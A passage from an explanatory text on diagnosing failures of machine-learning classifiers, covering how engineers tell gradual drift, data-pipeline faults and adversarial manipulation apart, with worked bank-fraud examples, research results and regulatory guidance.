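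The study probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Each change targeted either a substitute classifier or a substitute autoencoder, but not both. An attacker who targeted both in the same search, as Carlini and Wagner did with images, might avoid the side effects that led to the malware's detection.

### Holding back features for a second model

A defender can also plan for detection before an attack starts. In the Predict-Detect framework of Sethi and Kantardzic, engineers rank the features by how well they predict the answer and assign them alternately to two groups. They train the model that makes the decisions on one group and a hidden model, whose answers users never see, on the other. A bank might use the purchase amount and the type of shop for its decisions, and keep the time of day and the card's recent history for the hidden model.

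A thief who tests the bank with payments can learn which amounts and shops get through, but not how much the hidden features matter. His payments will therefore probably fool the first model but only sometimes fool the second. If the two models begin to disagree much more often than they did on the training data, the system requests labels for a batch of recent inputs. If the labels show that accuracy has fallen, it retrains both models.

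Sethi and Kantardzic argue that a model with fewer features can be safer in the long run. A model that uses every informative feature is harder to evade at first, but an attacker who keeps probing it learns to copy all of those features. The attacker's inputs then look just like legitimate ones, so the defender has nothing to detect or learn from.

They tested the framework on streams of 20,000 inputs, with a simulated attack starting halfway through. The table gives average accuracy over the stream, in percent. Predict-Detect has two figures, one for keeping the original split of features after an attack and one for making a new split. MD3, an earlier drift detector by the same researchers, monitors inputs on which the model is uncertain.

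| Task | No updates | MD3 | Predict-Detect (same split / new split) | Every input labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or automated mouse movements | 74.3 | 73.9 | 97.4 / 96.5 | 97.7 |
| Phishing websites | 68.9 | 68.5 | 90.1 / 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Handwritten 0 or 8 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 91.8 / 92.9 | 95.6 |
| Artificial data | 74.2 | 74.2 | 85.4 / 93.7 | 95.7 |

Predict-Detect needed labels for 2.5% to 5% of the inputs in these experiments, and for less than 6% on average across the whole study. Its accuracy was close to that of a system with a label for every input. MD3 detected none of the attacks, but it had little chance of doing so because the simulated attackers deliberately avoided inputs on which the model would be uncertain.

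Half of all inputs in the experiments were malicious, which also made the attacks much easier to detect. In the bank example, 200 crafted payments among 100,000 could raise the rate of disagreement by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the two models normally disagree on 5% of payments, the daily rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. The experiments used an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, which would be about 0.21 points here, so the bank would probably miss the attack.

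Investigators could still use the disagreements to choose which payments to check. If the models disagreed on all 200 crafted payments and on 5% of the others, about 4% of the payments they disagreed on would be crafted, compared with 0.2% of all payments.

The framework also depends on the attacker learning only from the system's responses. An attacker with a tenth of the training data, like the one in the malware study, could estimate which features matter without sending any queries. Making a new split after each attack carries a similar risk, because previously hidden features start to influence the visible decisions. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore advise keeping the old split as long as models retrained on it remain accurate enough.

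## Finding the cause of a collapse and responding to it

An alarm from a monitor shows that something has changed, but rarely why. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop where page visits by younger users suddenly drop. Three different causes could set off the same alarm. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers has skewed the traffic for a few days, engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, engineers need to retrain the model. If a change in the log format has corrupted the counts, they need to repair the pipeline.

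Practitioners find it harder to diagnose a shift than to detect one. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who run machine learning systems at banks, online shops and technology companies. In five of the groups, participants could easily detect a shift but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless change. One of them said of the metrics, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down." That participant's team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in how the company took in its source data. The study relies on what participants reported rather than on their dashboards or incident records, so it may miss some of what they do.

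### Signs of each cause

The table lists six kinds of evidence that engineers can collect after an alarm.

| Evidence | Drift | Manipulation | Data fault | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of onset | Gradual, or after an outside event | Any time, sometimes after a period of testing | Soon after a software release or failed job | Frequent releases coincide with many things by chance |
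| Spread | Everyone whose habits changed | A few accounts, cards or shops | Everyone served by the broken part | Attackers can use many accounts, and a fault can affect one small client |
| Features that moved | Several related ones | Those the attacker controls | Those from one source or calculation | Honest customers and thieves can change the same features |
| Scores of the failures | Widely spread | Often just on the safe side of the threshold | Often extreme | An attacker can leave a margin, and ordinary prices can cluster |
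| Repeated probing | Absent | Series of similar inputs | Exact repeats from automatic retries | Customers retry declined payments, and some attackers never probe |
| Clean copies of the inputs | None exist | Restore the right answer if somebody altered an original | Restore the right answer | The attacker may have created the input, so that it has no clean original |

The earlier fraud model, with log-odds of 0.02 × amount − 4, shows how scores can help distinguish an attack from a data error. If the bank blocks payments with an estimated risk of 50% or more, a thief can spend just under 200 euros, so his thefts will cluster just below the threshold. If the payment processor sends amounts in cents instead of euros, the model assigns ordinary lunches a fraud risk of nearly 100%. A cluster below the threshold doesn't prove an attack, because shops also like to charge 199 euros. Engineers should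 compare the cluster with the number of ordinary purchases at that price.

Engineers can test for a fault by running the model again on a clean copy of the input. For a payment, they recompute the features from the original transaction record. If the wrong answer becomes right, the error came from the processing. If it stays wrong, the cause could be drift or manipulation, because a thief's crafted purchase is a real purchase, accurately recorded. For an image, they take a second photograph. If the model gets that one right, they can rule out ordinary drift but can't tell manipulation from a fault, because the new photograph may have left out an attacker's sign or replaced an old frame from a frozen camera.

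The timing of a failure can mislead engineers about its cause, as it did in an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects a large amount of web traffic. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 caused duplicate entries in a file of features for its bot-detection system. The file doubled in size and the network began to fail. Computer Weekly reports that engineers first suspected a huge attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. The network also kept recovering briefly, as it might if an attacker were sending traffic in waves. These recoveries occurred because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the new file was faulty only when the query that generated it ran on a part of the database that had already received the change.

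Release records would help with such cases, but teams in the focus groups did not connect them to their alarms. One participant's team stored every version of its configuration but did not automatically compare the times of changes and shifts. Teams more often broke results down by group. In one incident, a model's outputs shifted in every group of customers, with more false positives in some and more missed cases in others. This suggested an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied the model. That model's team treats a shift as important only when several signals move together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions, because single signals gave too many false alarms.

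### Causal maps of the system

Only two of the seven focus groups described diagrams that trace data from source to model. In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose extending such diagrams to include the outside world. A map for the bank would have arrows from customers' habits to payments, then to recorded features, then to scores, and finally to decisions. It would also show what affects each step, such as the software version and the age of the stored data.

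Engineers use the map to find which subsystem first shows the change, then which component inside it could be responsible. If they find no internal cause, they use the map to check whether a known outside change, such as a holiday, could explain the shift.

At each arrow in the causal map, an investigator checks whether the relation between cause and effect has changed, or only the cause. If customers become younger and their spending changes as their age would predict, P(spending | age) is unchanged and the shift comes from P(age). If recorded spending drops although customers' ages have not changed, something has altered the relation itself, perhaps a broken calculation or an influence that the map omits.

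When two things change at once, engineers can divide the effect between them with Shapley values, a method from game theory. Suppose the mix of customers and the software both change, and the share of payments the classifier flags rises from 1% to 5.6%. In a simulation, the new mix with the old software gives 1.2%, and the old mix with the new software gives 5%. The new mix therefore adds 0.2 points if it is introduced before the new software and 0.6 points if it is introduced after, an average of 0.4. The new software adds 4 points if it is introduced first and 4.4 if it is introduced second, an average of 4.2. The two averages add up to the whole increase of 4.6 points, most of which comes from the software.

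*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, predicts that this kind of attribution will reduce unnecessary retraining. That is plausible, but the proposal for the maps includes no tests, only an illustration and a research agenda. The proposal also omits attackers as a possible cause. A thief who chooses his purchases to fool the classifier changes the payments before they reach the bank, so the engineers would find nothing wrong internally and would probably conclude that customers' habits had changed. They would need to add the thief to the map as a possible outside cause, along with the evidence that would point to him.

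### Finding which features moved

*Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) starts from a sensor network where an attacker controls some but not all of the sensors. The attacker can replay a sensor's readings from the day before, so a test on that sensor alone finds nothing unusual. But the replayed readings no longer fit those of the other sensors.

Suppose the readings of two thermometers in the same room each have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 0.45 degrees. If an attacker replaces one thermometer's readings with old ones unrelated to the present, the standard deviation of the difference rises to about 1.4 degrees. The difference alone doesn't show which thermometer is false, but a third thermometer that agrees with one of them would.

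Kulinski and colleagues' test therefore checks, for each feature j, whether

q(x_j | x_−j) = p(x_j | x_−j),

where x_−j stands for all the other features, and p and q are the old and new distributions. Estimating every conditional distribution separately would be slow. They instead fit one model to the joint distribution of the old data and one to that of the new data, then compare the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Since p(x) = p(x_j | x_−j) p(x_−j), and the last factor does not depend on x_j,

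∂ log p(x) / ∂x_j = ∂ log p(x_j | x_−j) / ∂x_j.

A single gradient calculation therefore gives the comparison for every feature. The feature with the largest average squared difference is the most likely cause.

In simulations with 25 sensors, the researchers shuffled one sensor's readings, which preserved their distribution but broke their relation to the other sensors' readings. When the other sensors were most informative about the compromised one, the method detected the attack and identified the right sensor 96% of the time, and 93% of the sensors it flagged had been compromised. When they were least informative, it succeeded only 13% of the time. Testing each sensor separately detected almost none of the attacks.

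Locating a shift took more data than detecting it. In one simulated network with three compromised sensors, 87% of alarms were correct with windows of 200 readings, but the method identified only 21% of the compromised sensors. With windows of 1,000 readings, it identified 76% of them, but only 60% of alarms were correct.

The results on real data were much worse, because real sensors also change over time for ordinary reasons. Kulinski and colleagues tested the method on data from household energy use, gas sensors, and COVID-19 deaths in ten American states. The basic method raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was an attack. When they raised the alarm threshold to allow for normal changes over time, the method detected 9% of attacks in the energy data, 2% in the gas data and none in the COVID-19 data. After they shuffled the records, which removed the drift, it detected 96%,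 100% and 83%. They conclude that telling harmless from adversarial shifts can be impossible without further assumptions.

*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) pursues the same goal by training a classifier to tell old data from new and finding the features that the classifier relies on most. With either method, the bank's engineers could learn that amounts had shifted relative to shops and times of day. They would need other evidence to determine whether the reason was a new sale, a unit error or a thief.

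### Reproducing the change on labelled data

Once engineers suspect a fault, they can simulate it on old records whose correct answers they know. Leest and colleagues developed this into a method that treats population changes and recording faults separately. Earlier in the same study, they showed that importance weighting works for real changes in users' behaviour but fails after a broken database join.

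Optimal transport, a method that matches new records to old ones, makes the opposite assumption, that the way data is recorded has changed but the right answers have not. For the model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel, its estimates of the F1 score had an average error of 0.05 after the failed join. But when users really had become less active, its error was 0.41, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When both changes happened together, importance weighting and optimal transport each did worse than assuming no change.

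The new method starts with the pipeline's logs, which record details such as whether a join succeeded, how old a stored value was, or which software version produced it. If the logs show that age is missing for 60% of current users, the engineers delete age from 60% of the old records and fill in the default value that the live system uses. They then reweight the old records to match the current population, using only features unaffected by the fault. Finally, they run the model on these records and compare its predictions with the known labels.

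If V is the model's performance under given conditions, the estimated gain from repairing fault j is

gain = V(current population, current faults except j) − V(current population, current faults).

Leest and colleagues tested this on the 12 public datasets from TableShift and on data about music subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. They added simulated faults, including missing values, out-of-date records and changed conversions, to data in which the population also differed. With missing values in the music data, the combined method's average error in the F1 score was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. The combined method usually did best, but for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values, its error was 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change.

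They also followed the music model through 12 simulated weeks with five faults, while labels arrived 37 days late. The size of a fault was a poor guide to which one to fix first. In week 6, many user profiles failed to load, but repairing this would have made little difference, and the most useful repair was to a table that converted payment codes. In week 9, the method identified the best repair, which was to correct the units of monetary amounts. Without reweighting for the current population, the same repair seemed slightly harmful. In week 12, updating the old activity records would have lowered the F1 score.

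The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, as the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled. The researchers did not establish why, but a new relation between activity and cancellation would cause such a fall, and neither reweighting nor imitating a fault would reproduce it. The tests also assumed that engineers had identified each fault correctly. Errors grew when some of four simultaneous faults were left unidentified, but the study did not test manipulation or what happens if engineers blame the wrong component.

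### An incident at the bank

Suppose the bank's labels show that, a week ago, missed frauds rose from 100 to 300 in a day. Of the bank's last 20 alarms, 10 came from data faults, 8 from drift and 2 from manipulation, so the engineers start with odds of 5 to 4 to 1. They then apply Bayes' rule, multiplying each part of the odds by how probable the new evidence would be if that were the cause. The probabilities below are invented, but a bank could estimate its own from past incidents.

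The engineers first learn that the rise began on the day of a software release. They estimate that 60% of faults begin on release days. The bank releases software every ten days, so drift or an attack has a 10% chance of starting on a release day by coincidence.

Next, they use the previous software to recompute the features of the missed payments from the original records. The features don't change, and the classifier still approves the payments. This would happen in perhaps 5% of faults, those where the error is in the original records, and in 95% of cases of drift or manipulation.

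They then find that nearly all the extra missed frauds took place at four online shops. They put the probability of this at 50% if the cause is manipulation and 5% if it is drift or a fault. Finally, they find that two weeks earlier, several new cards had been used for series of payments at the same shops, each payment slightly larger than the last, until the bank declined one. They put the probability of this at 40% if the cause is manipulation, 5% if it is drift and 2% if it is a fault.

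| Evidence so far | Data fault | Drift | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past alarms only | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Began on a release day | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Recomputed features unchanged | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Concentrated at four shops | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| Earlier series of rising payments | under 1% | 5% | 95% |

The release was the wrong explanation, though it looked like a good one. The most useful step was recomputing the features, which was quick and left little evidence of a fault.

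The final 95% assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known, which may not be true. If four shops became popular with customers who buy increasingly expensive items, drift could explain both the concentration and the rising payments. Raising the last probability for drift from 5% to 20% would lower the probability of manipulation to 83%. The engineers would still act on that, but they should check some of the payments with the cardholders before blocking the shops.

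They can also stop retraining before they have a diagnosis. Suppose retraining on contaminated data would prolong an attack by a day and cost $200,000, while delaying retraining by a day would cost $10,000 if the cause is drift. Even after the release has reduced the probability of manipulation to 3%, the expected cost of retraining is about $5,700, compared with about $1,100 for waiting.

### Matching the response to the cause

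Drift calls for updating the model, and how to update it depends on what has changed. If only the mix of customers is different, reweighting the old data may be enough. If only the frequency of fraud has changed, the bank can adjust the model's predicted odds of fraud. If the same payment now has a different meaning, the bank needs new labels and has to retrain the model. Sometimes it is better to wait, since a focus-group participant described models that adapted to a passing event and then did worse once it was over.

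If the cause is a data fault, engineers need to repair it, recompute the damaged features and rerun the affected cases. They also need to correct or remove the damaged records before anyone uses them for training. Rerunning a case can allow a bank to release a payment it has held, but it can't undo a purchase that was already declined.

Retraining a model on faulty data can leave the bank worse off once somebody fixes the fault. If amounts arrive in cents and the bank retrains the simple fraud model on them, the model will learn log-odds of about 0.0002 × amount − 4, which gives the right answers as long as the fault lasts. When the payment processor goes back to euros, the model will rate the risk of a 300-euro purchase at about 2% instead of 88%. Even a 3,000-euro purchase will get only 3%, so the bank will approve nearly everything.

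If the cause is manipulation, the engineers should set aside the suspect data, stop automatic retraining and, if the attacker may have poisoned earlier data, return to a model trained before the poisoning. In the meantime, they can block the four shops or send the shops' payments to investigators. Retraining immediately would help the thief because labels arrive late. By the day of the alarm, the bank knows that the 200 crafted payments from the first day were fraudulent, but it has received no complaints about the 1,400 since then and has recorded them as genuine. A model retrained on all 1,600 would learn that only 12.5% of payments with this pattern are fraudulent and would continue to approve them. About a week later, when the labels are correct, the same payments become useful training data.

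Mistaking drift for an attack can also be expensive. If the engineers freeze the model for two weeks, the extra missed fraud in the earlier example costs $140,000, and honest customers may find their payments blocked. Spending a day reversing the software release because they mistook an attack for a fault costs $200,000.

In *A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation*, Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva (2025) argue that one adaptive system can handle both drift and adversarial inputs, without separate responses, because both create a mismatch between training data and current data. Their system combines drift detection, adversarial training and continual updates. It also looks for suspicious training examples among outliers and rejects an example if the model does better on validation data without it.

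Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues report an average F1 score above 99% on CIC-IDS2017, a collection of labelled network traffic. If engineers know which traffic is malicious, training on it helps whether the attacker was avoiding the detector or had changed methods for other reasons. The bank does not have such labels in the first week. The researchers also acknowledge that filtering can remove rare but valid examples, which is why they apply it only to outliers. The first honest customers of a new shopping app would probably be outliers too, so such a filter could delay adaptation to real drift.

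### What official texts ask for

In May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published guidance on securing AI data, written with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies. It treats data supply chain problems, maliciously modified data and drift as separate risks and recommends practices for each. *Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle*, a security company's summary, says that the guidance associates gradual change with normal drift and abrupt change with possible poisoning, and that its recommended practices include continuous monitoring of inputs and outputs, regular retraining on fresh data and data cleansing.

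Whether a change is gradual or abrupt is weak evidence of its cause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the same document, describes drift as either gradual or sudden. Suppose 90% of the bank's data faults, 25% of its drift and 80% of its attacks begin abruptly. With the bank's starting odds, an abrupt onset raises the probability of manipulation only from 10% to 13%, because most abrupt changes are faults. An attacker can also poison data slowly, as with the running mean. Regular retraining helps against drift, but the bank should suspend it while investigating a possible attack.

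The US government's attack taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary and sets no required level of robustness.

The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for faults and attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. Article 15 would therefore apply to the lender's model in the earlier examples, but not to the bank's fraud classifier.
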